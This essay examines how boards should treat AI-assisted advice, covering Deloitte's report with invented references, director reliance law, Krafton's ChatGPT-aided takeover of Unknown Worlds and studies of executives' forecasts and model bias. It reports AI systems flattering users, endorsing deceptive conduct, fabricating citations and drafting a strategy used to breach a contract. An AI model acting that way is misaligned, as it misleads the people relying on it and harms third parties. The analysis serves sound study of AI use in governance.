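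Questions about the report continued after it was corrected. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the new version. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" but did not mention the rewritten passage on the court case. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors, and two academics doubted that their newly cited work was relevant. A later version of the department's page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026), records more corrections in February 2026.

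Rudge complained that the new version sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had no clear basis in evidence. His inference is sound for any claim supported only by the literature. If a conclusion stays the same after every source cited for it is replaced, it was not based on the original sources. That is harmless if the conclusion came from the code or the interviews, but serious if somebody wrote it first and looked for support afterwards. Deloitte numbered its interviews and internal documents in the footnotes, so the department could trace some conclusions back to them.

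### From a department to a boardroom

Rishniw and her colleagues were officials, so the law of directors' duties did not apply to them, but their position was close to that of non-executive directors. They needed an independent view of a complicated system, and they hired a well-known firm partly for its name. They believed they were buying the work of human experts and one AI tool they had approved, but some of the text came from tools they had not approved.

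A board would be less likely to discover a made-up reference, because consultants' reports to boards are usually confidential. The department published Deloitte's report, so an outsider with the right expertise could read the footnotes, and Australia's freedom of information law later led to the release of the letters. If Calder's directors had commissioned a similar report on the software that runs Penrose's cold stores, perhaps twenty people would have seen it, and probably none of them would have known the literature well enough to notice that a cited book didn't exist.

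The errors would then be discovered only if the decision went badly and somebody sued. Suppose the board of an Australian company had bought the Deloitte report about the company's own software and relied on it to approve a A$30 million replacement. If the new system failed, the directors would want to show that they were entitled to rely on their consultants.

### Delegating a decision: sections 198D and 190

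A board that reads a report and then votes is taking advice, whereas a board that authorises the finance director to choose a new system is delegating. Section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act allows directors to delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". Bell points out in his lecture that an AI bot is not a person under the Act. Directors therefore have no power to delegate to one, and the section will not protect them if they try.

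The outcome is less clear when the finance director is the delegate and an AI system makes the choice. Under section 190, directors are responsible for a delegate's actions as if they had acted themselves. They are not responsible if, after making any inquiry the circumstances called for, they believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds that the delegate was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether the delegate must be competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He also asks whether a delegate who simply uses AI to perform the task has in substance passed the power to the AI, which section 198D does not allow.

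Because he is a sitting judge, he leaves both questions open. On the first, both kinds of competence seem necessary, because a finance director who is good at choosing software but naive about language models is not competent to use one to choose software. On the second, a court would probably want to know whether she made any decision of her own.

In Bell's view, whether the directors' trust was reasonable would also depend on the type of AI, such as whether it drew only on a closed and carefully curated database. Directors could easily misapply this test by confusing a privately hosted system with one that uses a curated database. MyAssist ran in a private cloud, which kept clients' information confidential but didn't prevent a model from generating a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The models it used were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

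### Relying on advice: section 189

Section 189 contains Australia's reliance defence. If a director meets its conditions, the court presumes her reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

The advice must come from an employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a committee of directors. Bell reads "expert" to mean a person, and that person must have "given or prepared" the advice. The section therefore does not cover a director who follows a chatbot's answer. The Deloitte report would probably qualify because the firm gave it to the client, even if software prepared some of the pages.

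The director must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the subject is within the adviser's competence. In July 2025 few directors would have doubted Deloitte's competence. Bell suggests that directors may now also need reasonable grounds to believe that the adviser is competent to use AI responsibly. A general question about this would have achieved little with Deloitte, which told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had been trained in responsible use, including the need to check all output against the sources.

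Finally, the director must act in good faith and independently assess the advice, taking into account her knowledge of the company and the company's complexity. Bell wonders how anyone could do this with AI output when neither the underlying data nor the reasoning is knowable. His doubt applies most strongly to a recommendation given without reasons. If a report sets out arguments and evidence, a director can assess them without knowing how the report was written. She can ask whether undocumented software rules fit what the company's own engineers say, and whether a cheaper repair would do. Such an assessment would not have exposed the invented quotation, but a court is unlikely to expect directors to look up the paragraph numbers in an expert's footnotes.

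Whether section 189 protected the board would depend largely on when it voted. A board that approved the replacement in July 2025 would probably be protected. By 25 August, the board would have known that some of the books did not exist, and would have had an assurance, written within hours, that nothing else was wrong. By 28 August, it would have known that the assurance was mistaken. Directors must inquire once something makes them suspicious, so a board that voted on 28 August without demanding a fresh check would have a poor defence.

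Directors should also read the adviser's disclaimers. Even in the corrected report, Deloitte wrote that it had not tried to verify its supplementary sources independently except where it said so, and that nobody should rely on the report as legal advice. A director could hardly argue that she had relied on the firm to check the literature or to describe *Amato* accurately.

### Delaware and the United Kingdom

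Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporation law contains the reliance defence. British company law has no equivalent list of people on whom directors may rely. The nearest provision is section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to exercise independent judgment.

| Provision | Whom directors may rely on | What directors must do | Effect |
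|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 189 | Employees, professional advisers and experts, other directors and officers, committees | Act in good faith and assess the advice independently | The court presumes that the reliance was reasonable |
| Delaware, section 141(e) | Company records, officers, employees, committees, and outside advisers whom the company selected with reasonable care | Rely in good faith, and reasonably believe that an outside adviser is competent in the matter | Full protection |
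| United Kingdom, section 173 | No list | Exercise independent judgment | No automatic protection |

Delaware's wording is more generous to directors than Australia's. It does not expressly require an independent assessment, and it mentions the company's records without tying them to any person. A lawyer could argue that a software-generated forecast saved in the company's files is a record, so a director who relied on it would be protected even though no person wrote it. The argument seems weak, because a forecast is closer to an opinion than to a ledger or a set of minutes.

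Delaware's courts have also held that section 141(e) protects directors who rely on others in good faith, but not those who do so blindly. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court refused this protection to the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the sale of the company after a twenty-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, without seeing the terms in writing. Directors who approve a purchase because an AI system recommended it, without asking how it arrived at the price, would face much the same objection.

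The British rule is the same for human and machine advisers. If Calder is a British company, a director who votes for the AI paper without reading it has failed to exercise independent judgment, and so has one who always votes with the finance director. Directors may take advice, but they must then make up their own minds. A court can excuse a director who has breached a duty but acted honestly and reasonably. Australia has no direct equivalent of section 173, but Bell notes that its directors must also keep their own discretion, and that they breach their duty if they blindly follow another person's direction.

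### Whose belief is rational?

An Australian director who cannot use the reliance defence in section 189 may still be protected by the business judgment rule in section 180(2). The rule requires that she acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest, informed herself as far as she reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. She currently has to prove all this herself, whereas section 189 puts the burden of proof on her opponent.

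The standard of rationality is low. In a 2018 judgment that Bell quotes, Justice Elliott held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, so long as there is some arguable reasoning. A director who adopts an AI recommendation without examining it may fail even this test. Godwin points out that the rational belief must be the director's own, and she can't adopt a system's reasoning if she has no way to see it. Another Australian case that Bell cites, *ASIC v Rich*, also requires a decision "consciously made".

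Three of Calder's directors might vote to buy Penrose for different reasons. One has only glanced at the recommendation. Another has read the paper and agrees that Penrose's depots would fill a gap in Calder's network. The third admits that she cannot judge the forecast, but knows that the model did well on several hundred past deals, while the managers' forecasts have been poor.

Under the Australian rule, the first director would probably fail, and the second would probably pass even if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong, because she has a business reason of her own. The third director's case is less clear. She reasons about the adviser rather than about Penrose, but her reasoning is arguable, and that seems to be all Elliott's test requires. She would be safer if she also asked whether Penrose resembles the deals on which the model did well, because she would then have a reason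 specific to this purchase.

A fake citation does not make a director's reasoning irrational, because a belief can be rational even if it rests on false information. The citation can mean she failed to inform herself as the rule requires, but only if it was unreasonable for her to think she knew enough.

### When a competent manager has checked the output

There is a strong argument that AI output counts as ordinary information once a competent manager has checked it, which would make much of this analysis unnecessary. Managers have always used tools that the board never sees, such as spreadsheets and search engines, and directors may rely on managers without verifying their work unless something looks wrong. A finance director who checks a model's forecast and puts her name to it has "given" that forecast within the meaning of section 189, and she is responsible for it from then on. If section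 189 excluded every board paper that software had helped to prepare, it would soon give directors very little protection.

In a 2020 passage that Bell quotes, the legal scholars Natania Locke and Helen Bird expected information and advice to become increasingly independent of human authors. They thought the reliance provisions might then prove "unnecessarily restrictive" and need amendment. Deirdre Ahern, whom he also quotes, thinks the law may come to treat the use of AI much like delegation to a supervised employee. She adds that using AI calls for further caution because it is hard to know how an algorithm has gone wrong.

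Bell already agrees that an expert may use AI and still give expert advice. The remaining disagreement is about how much directors may assume when they are told that somebody checked the AI's output. In September 2025 Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies, and had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later its chief executive wrote that staff had not followed the appropriate review processes. Depending on which account is right, either trained reviewers at a leading firm can miss a fake book, or a leading firm can report a proper review that did not take place.

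References are also among the easiest things to check, because a reviewer can look up whether a book exists. Checking a forecast or a summary of 2,000 pages takes much more skill and time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt, makes a hurried reviewer less likely to check such work. Models newer than the one Deloitte used invent references less often, but they still do it. Bell mentions that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, was embarrassed in April 2026 by AI inventions in a court filing.

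So checked AI output can be ordinary information, but a board still has to find out what the checking involved. A good example is the check that the department's own staff did after the scandal broke. They went through the references one by one and recorded whether each was accurate, what was wrong with it and where to find the source. They found that Deloitte had credited a parliamentary report to the wrong committee and swapped the first names of an article's two authors.

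### What management should answer

Bell recommends a provenance policy that would ask managers whether and how they used AI, what they verified, and whether they consider the result reliable and accurate. Each question would have helped Deloitte's client only if somebody had asked it precisely.

If the department had asked whether the authors used AI, a simple yes would have been true but misleading, because the department already knew about the tool for analysing code and might have assumed the answer referred only to that. Boards should ask about each part of the work separately, including the summaries and the references. When they ask how advisers used AI, they should find out what instructions the advisers gave it. A director who learned that the team had asked a chatbot to "complete" the citations might well have asked what was missing from them.

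A board needs to know what the reviewer checked, what they checked it against, and how many errors they found. For an important paper, it can ask two people to check separately. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer has then caught 40% of the errors the first one found. If she catches 40% of all errors, her eight imply a total of about twenty. Together the two have found fourteen, so about six remain. This method underestimates the total when some errors are hard for anyone to spot, but it would still be a better guide than an assurance that the problem is confined to the footnotes.

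Managers who answer the last question are judging their own work, and most will say that it is reliable. The board would learn more by also asking which conclusions would change if the parts that AI produced were wrong. Deloitte could probably have answered that its findings about the code did not depend on the legal scholarship. The department could then have focused its own checks on the conclusions that did.

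These questions work only if the people asked know the answers and give them truthfully. Deloitte's policy already required staff to tell clients about AI use, but they didn't. A board can write the questions into consultants' contracts and withhold part of the fee until it has the answers. According to HCAMag, Australian officials have told the large firms that they will have to disclose where they use generative AI on government work. Deborah O'Neill, a Labor senator, suggested that clients should verify that consultants have used no AI at all. That would be hard to enforce, since no test reliably detects AI in a finished document. It would also have ruled out the code analysis that the department wanted.

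Written answers can also improve the directors' legal position, and they let the board know who made a statement that turns out to be false. When a manager states that she opened every source, she gives the board information of her own, which section 189 allows directors to rely on if they have reason to think she is competent and have assessed what she told them.

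## Krafton's chief executive follows a chatbot against legal advice

In June 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the people who had sold Krafton a game studio. A colleague had just warned him that firing the studio's leaders would not cancel the debt. Krafton fired them anyway, and on 16 March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, ruled that the company had broken the purchase contract. Vice Chancellor Lori Will's opinion, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), is the main public record of how Kim used the chatbot.

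### A contract that made sales expensive

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million in October 2021. Krafton also promised an earnout, an extra payment that depends on how a business performs after its sale. Once the studio's revenue over its best four consecutive quarters passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for every further dollar, up to $250 million. The earnout period ran to the end of 2025, and the sellers could extend it by six months.

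This formula gave Krafton a reason to want lower sales. Between $69.8 million and about $150 million of revenue, each extra dollar the studio took in would cost Krafton more than three dollars. To protect the sellers, the contract let the studio's three leaders run it and decide when to launch its games as long as any one of them still worked there. The three were the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and Ted Gill, who became chief executive. Krafton could dismiss them only for "cause", which the contract limited to serious misconduct such as fraud or an intentional act of dishonesty.

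In spring 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* that August. Krafton's finance staff forecast that a successful launch would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton itself valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

### What Park warned and what ChatGPT answered

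By the end of May, Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department and Maria Park, the company's head of corporate development, who also sat on the studio's board. On 2 June, Park wrote to him that even after a dismissal with cause, Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout if the game sold well enough. She thought a dismissal would achieve little except punishment, and would risk a lawsuit and damage to Krafton's reputation. Her advice on this legal question was sound, but nothing in the opinion suggests that she is a lawyer, and Will does not report what the legal department told Kim.

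Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He admitted at trial that he had later deleted this chat, so his prompts are lost. The answer is known only from a message to Park, in which he complained that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling the earnout would be difficult. The wording hints that he had asked more than once and that earlier answers had been more encouraging. This inference rests on only one translated message, but if it's right, further questioning moved ChatGPT towards the correct answer. Kim asked Park to contact the legal department, and she sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders control.

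The opinion does not show ChatGPT withdrawing its answer about the earnout. At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. When he asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he sent to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations.

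Will found that Krafton followed most of this strategy over the next month, and she matched three of its recommendations to events.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Tell the public first that Krafton is protecting quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites on 12 June, which claimed falsely that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
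| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code, by legal and technical means | Took over the studio's publishing access on Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games, so that the studio could not release *Subnautica 2* |
| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter on 10 June demanding that they return to their old jobs, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

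Krafton and Gill also discussed a partial payment, but the talks stalled. On 27 June Yoon wrote to Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent dismissal letters to all three leaders. Its only stated reason was that they intended to release the game too early.

### What the two boards knew

The same day, Krafton removed the three from Unknown Worlds' board and appointed three of its own people, including Yoon, to join Park. The new board resolved that the studio could not release *Subnautica 2* without further review and a majority vote of the directors. The board said in the resolution that it had reviewed the game and found it unready, but Will thought the trial evidence suggested that this was a pretext. Park and Yoon both knew that Kim had been consulting ChatGPT. Will did not say in the opinion whether the other two directors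 knew, or whether anyone mentioned it before the vote.

The opinion contains even less about Krafton's own board. It does not show what anyone told the directors about the earnout, Park's warning or the takeover, or whether they approved any of them. Boards usually hear about a liability of that size, so the gap doesn't prove that the directors were unaware of it. The sellers' representative, Fortis Advisors, had sued Krafton for breach of contract, and the case did not depend on what Krafton's directors knew.

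Kim, himself a director, wrote to Park that for someone in his position, being a pushover "would even amount to breach of fiduciary duty". He was partly right, since directors have a duty to look after a company's money. But they owe that duty to the company, which might have done better by paying or continuing to negotiate. A board that had read Park's message could at least have considered that.

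### The ruling and the settlement

By the trial in November 2025, Krafton had stopped using its claim about a premature release to justify the dismissals. It argued instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three leaders had copied company data. Both complaints were partly true. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a *Subnautica* film, and the two founders had downloaded about 172,000 files between them.

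Will found that neither complaint met the contract's test, which she read as requiring an intent to deceive. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for months, and its finance team had processed the cut in their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. She called the downloads wrong, but accepted that the leaders were trying to protect the studio's work because they expected Krafton to lock them out.

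The judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with full control of the studio, including the launch and the Steam account. She let him decide whether to bring back the founders as advisers, and declared the new board's resolution ineffective where it interfered with his authority. Because Krafton had kept him out for 258 days, she extended the earnout period by 258 days, to 15 September 2026, and preserved the sellers' option to extend it by another six months. She left the question of damages to a second phase of the case.

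That phase never produced a ruling. Krafton said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options. The studio released *Subnautica 2* in early access in May and sold more than four million copies. On 30 June the two sides settled and agreed to withdraw all their lawsuits, according to The Korea Times' *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (2026). There was apparently no decision on appeal. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* adds that Krafton will pay bonuses to all the studio's staff in three annual instalments, and that Gill is leaving again. Gill told Bloomberg that the developers would receive "significantly more" than the original deal provided. He had a reason to present the settlement that way, but if he is right, Krafton's attempt to save money made the purchase more expensive.

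### Bad advice, a bad choice of adviser or a bad aim

Kim's critics could mean that ChatGPT gave him bad advice, that he should have listened to his colleagues and lawyers instead, or that his plan was wrong no matter who recommended it.

ChatGPT's one surviving answer about cancelling the earnout was right and agreed with Park's, but its later strategy was much worse. It recommended locking down publishing rights, although the contract gave the studio's leaders control over launches. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether Kim had shown it that clause. The strategy also recommended outside consultation and memorandums on the contract, which a careful company would have used to test the plan before carrying it out. It included an instruction to "log all communications", but Kim evidently did not log his chats.

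On 2 June Park and ChatGPT gave Kim much the same unwelcome answer, and he looked for a way around both. Krafton's legal department then drafted the letter to the founders. It therefore isn't quite accurate that Kim preferred a chatbot to his lawyers. If shareholders had sued him for a lack of care, a court might have had to examine how he weighed these sources and whether the business judgment rule protected him. A contract claim doesn't raise those questions, because a company can take excellent advice and still break its contract.

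The judgment comes closest to the criticism of the plan itself, though it rests more on Krafton's actions than on Kim's motive. Wanting to pay less is not wrongful, and Krafton was free to offer the sellers a settlement. It lost because it dismissed three people without cause and took back control it had promised them. Kim's motive mattered mainly as a reason to disbelieve Krafton's later explanations. The contract also banned any action whose primary purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout, but Will had left that issue for the second phase.

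Some coverage gave the chatbot a larger role. Tom's Hardware blamed the advice in its headline, *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court*, but called the breach of contract the main issue in the article. In *Krafton CEO uses ChatGPT to dodge $250 million bonus payout*, Singharia reported that the court told company leaders to make independent decisions instead of relying on AI, but Will wrote no such instruction. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Korean Gaming Giant Must Rehire Studio CEO* (2026) led with the reinstatement.

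Kim was also considering dismissals before the first exchange with ChatGPT that the opinion describes, and the part of the strategy that Will quotes does not recommend firing anyone. Yoon had a draft announcement to fans ready by 4 June and was the one who proposed going ahead with the takeover. But ChatGPT suggested Project X, and the Steam lockout it recommended helped Krafton take control of the studio. A law firm's title, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (A&O Shearman, 2026), seems about right, because "AI-aided" leaves Kim responsible for the takeover.

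### Asking again until the answer suits

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user wants. It comes partly from training, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer the ones that agree with them. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

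In experiments with 1,604 participants, the same researchers found that people who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Personal quarrels differ from company disputes, and newer models may behave differently. Still, Kim's messages read rather like one side of a personal quarrel. He told Park that it wasn't about the money and that "it just feels awful to be taken advantage of".

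We can't tell whether ChatGPT flattered him without the deleted chat. The surviving evidence fits a simpler weakness, that a model will usually work on whatever question it gets. ChatGPT gave a discouraging answer when he asked about cancelling the earnout, but when he then asked for a plan in case the talks failed, it produced one. The part of the plan that Will quotes does not return to the earlier problem.

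Asking the same question repeatedly makes this worse. If a model includes a crucial warning in four answers out of five, and the answers are independent, a user who asks ten times in fresh chats has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one answer without the warning. He may sincerely believe that answer is the best of the ten, and a board that sees only that answer can't know about the other nine.

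The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to use independent judgment and give candid advice. Under the same rules, a company's lawyer represents the company, not its chief executive, and may have to go to the board if an executive is about to break the law in a way that would seriously harm the company. A breach of contract won't always trigger that duty, and Krafton's lawyers in South Korea work under different rules. But a general counsel who has given a warning remembers it and can at least ask to see the directors. ChatGPT gave its answers to Kim, and he could choose who else saw them.

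Executives also pick human advisers who are likely to agree with them. A chief executive who dislikes one law firm's opinion can hire another, or choose a banker who rarely advises against a deal. Without software, Kim could still find people who agreed with him. Park told him the game was not in such bad shape, but other Krafton executives said it wasn't ready, and Yoon favoured the takeover. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, wrote to a colleague that people seemed to be creating excuses not to pay.

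A chatbot is cheaper and more private than another human adviser. A second law firm takes days and charges a fee, and anyone Kim consulted might object, refuse to help or later testify. Park's and Oliveira's messages both became evidence against Krafton. An executive can develop a plan with ChatGPT in an evening, before any colleague can object. Whether management shops for advice among lawyers or chatbots, a board can respond by asking for the advice it rejected as well as the advice it followed, including chatbot answers. At Krafton, the directors would then have seen both Park's warning and ChatGPT's first answer.

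### Why the chats became evidence

In American litigation, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents, including conversations with chatbots. ChatGPT's answers reached the court despite Kim's deletion because he had repeated one to Park in a message and forwarded the strategy to Yoon. He also had to answer questions about them at trial.

Legal privilege might have protected his questions if he had asked a lawyer instead. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' direct use of AI may not be privileged when it doesn't involve legal advice from a lawyer. Will did not rule on whether such use is privileged, but other American judges have started to rule on the question.

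In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a finance executive facing fraud charges had used Anthropic's Claude to work out a possible defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's terms gave the executive no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He also held that sending the documents to lawyers afterwards did not change this. He suggested that the outcome might have been different if the lawyers had directed the executive to use Claude.

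A federal magistrate judge in Michigan gave AI chats more protection the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, because a separate rule protects work done to prepare for litigation. He reasoned that AI programs are tools, not people, so typing something into one did not disclose it to an opponent. An executive planning a takeover would have more trouble using that rule, since much of what he types is business strategy.

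Privilege may also explain some of the attention ChatGPT received in the Krafton case. Will could quote the chatbot's strategy at length, but her opinion includes almost none of the legal department's private advice to Kim. The public record doesn't show whether his lawyers warned him against the takeover or encouraged it.

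## Executives forecast a share price with ChatGPT or with colleagues

Changhan Kim deleted his chat with ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether it made him surer of a plan he already favoured. Measuring that effect requires a record of what people thought before they consulted the chatbot. *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), reports an experiment that kept such a record. About 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia before and after consulting either ChatGPT or one another.

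### Two forecasts of the same price

Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes an experiment in which participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent price, which had risen sharply, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half of them, chosen at random, then discussed the share in small groups. The other half put questions to ChatGPT and were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone submitted a revised forecast, and a month later the researchers compared the forecasts with the actual price. Çelebi identifies the tool only as a ChatGPT model without real-time market data.

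The two groups started with similar expectations and moved in opposite directions.

| | Asked ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts that included decimals | More common | Less common |

Çelebi reports the direction in which accuracy and confidence changed, but not by how much. The researchers took decimals in a forecast as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can know a share price to the cent a month ahead.

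The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. ChatGPT relied on data from a period when Nvidia's share price kept rising, and may have extended the trend. Many participants said its detailed and confident answers impressed them, and they gave those answers more weight than their own judgment. Having so much information also made them feel they knew everything. IOL's *Decisões tomadas com IA podem ser menos seguras, diz estudo* (2025) adds that people who look at a steep chart tend to feel that the rise can't last, a feeling chatbots don't have. In the discussion groups, nobody wanted to be the most optimistic, so people moderated their forecasts. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them against each other.

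### How much one share can prove

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who was in them. But the accuracy result may not apply to other forecasts, because about 300 people made forecasts and all of them were checked against the price of a single share.

The averages show how easily the result could have gone the other way. Suppose both groups began with the same average forecast, and Nvidia had ended the month $3 above it. The ChatGPT group's average would have moved closer to the truth, from $3 away to $2.11 away, and the peer group's would have moved further off, from $3 to $5.20. The article would then have reported that ChatGPT improved executives' forecasts. Nvidia's price can move by $3 in a day. (This is arithmetic on group averages, and individual errors could behave a little differently.)

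Share prices are also unusually hard to predict. University of Chicago's *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves* describes a live test on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements, in which the best AI models explained about 17% of same-day share-price moves. The standard measure, which compares a company's earnings with analysts' expectations, explains about 5%. If most of the movement is unexplained even after the news is out, a forecast for a month ahead is largely a guess, and the more cautious forecasts happened to be more accurate.

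The effect on confidence is better supported, because it doesn't depend on Nvidia's later share price. But decimals are an indirect measure of confidence, since some participants may have copied a figure from ChatGPT's answer without feeling any surer of it. A better test would have been to ask each person for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the price, because researchers can check over many forecasts whether such ranges are too narrow.

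A bigger problem for directors is that the experiment changed two things at once, because the ChatGPT users worked alone while the others worked in groups. Nobody reconsidered their forecast alone and without help, so we can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of having nobody to argue with. Nor did anyone consult ChatGPT and then debate the answer with colleagues, which is what directors usually do when they use it to prepare for a meeting. The researchers sensibly recommend that combination, but their experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

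### Whether language models follow the trend

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o expects past trends to continue. The researchers used 1,283 contests from a website where people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the following week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns (percentage gains or losses) without company names and asked it to rank the stocks.

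GPT-4o's rankings gave the latest week's return more than ten times as much weight as the previous week's, while people's rankings gave it about three times as much. GPT-4o was therefore following the recent trend, even though the stocks tended to reverse, with recent winners doing slightly worse than the others in the next week.

In a related test on the whole American stock market, better instructions helped only a little. Telling the model to avoid human biases made little difference. The most effective prompt, which included a summary of research on how investors extrapolate, reduced the weight the model put on the latest month by about 30%. GPT-4o could name extrapolation as a common bias when asked, but it still extrapolated in its forecasts.

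The same researchers also tested the model's forecast ranges. They gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for a low, an expected and a high figure for the next month, with a 10% chance of a return below the low figure and a 10% chance of one above the high figure. Accurate ranges would contain 80% of outcomes, but the model's contained only 69% across 485 forecasts. A range made by dropping the top and bottom tenth of the past returns would have contained 78%. The model was also optimistic. Its forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.38%.

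This affects one of the Nvidia researchers' recommendations reported by IOL, to ask the AI for a confidence interval. A range is more useful than a single figure, but a director should assume that a language model's range is too narrow. She should be at least as suspicious of the finance director's range. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which American finance chiefs' 80% ranges contained the actual outcome only 36% of the time. The finance chiefs were forecasting the whole market, not individual stocks, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

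Trend-following is still unproven as an explanation for the Nvidia forecasts. GPT-4o forecast returns below the historical average when Chen and colleagues showed it price charts, and above the average when they showed it charts of monthly returns. The executives looked at a price chart, so one who uploaded it to ChatGPT might have received a fairly pessimistic forecast.

Executives who simply asked about Nvidia by name may have got an answer influenced by the company's fame. In a preliminary American study, researchers had four newer models, including ChatGPT 5.0, build share portfolios, and the models almost always chose Nvidia. The Taiwanese journalist 余 reports in *AI選股致命傷！美NBER研究示警* that the companies the models recommended had almost ten times as many news articles as the average listed company, and that the researchers thought media attention was the main reason for the models' choices.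 A board might see the same effect if it asked a chatbot to suggest takeover targets.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, but *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that a language model extrapolated from past returns, and it proposes further training as a remedy. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested four models and found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information in their recommendations. With proper guidance and supervision, though, the models could beat the market, which suggests that the quality of the advice depends considerably on the person asking.

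### Too much trust and too little

Studies have found that people sometimes trust machine advice too much and sometimes distrust it too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding studies of automation bias in 1999. In their simulated flying task, people with an automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, while people without the aid caught most of them. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention.

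Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine after seeing it err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. Their participants watched a statistical model predict how well business students would do. Many then refused to rely on the model because they had seen its mistakes, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments adjusted their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters adjusted less than other people and were less accurate as a result.

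Part of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from what the participants had seen. Those who rejected the algorithm had usually just watched it fail. The Nvidia executives got no feedback for a month, so they had seen no errors when they revised their forecasts. Boards normally face a similar wait, since an acquisition can take years to succeed or fail. They are therefore more likely to trust a tool too much at first, but after an embarrassing forecast they are more likely to throw it out even though it still does better than the managers.

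A single failed deal should lower a board's confidence in its forecasting model less than it probably will. Suppose Calder's directors are 80% sure that their model is good, meaning that 70% of the deals it gives a 70% chance pay off. They see a 20% chance that it is poor and only half of those deals pay off. If they buy Penrose on a 70% forecast and lose money, their confidence in the model should drop from 80% to about 71% (0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5)). One bad deal is weak evidence against the model, because three in ten such deals fail even if the model is good.

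Skilled professionals can also rely too much on AI. In a 2023 experiment with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 did better at creative work but 23% worse on a business problem than colleagues who worked without it (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 23% figure is weak evidence about current AI. But it may remain hard to know in advance which tasks an AI system is good at.

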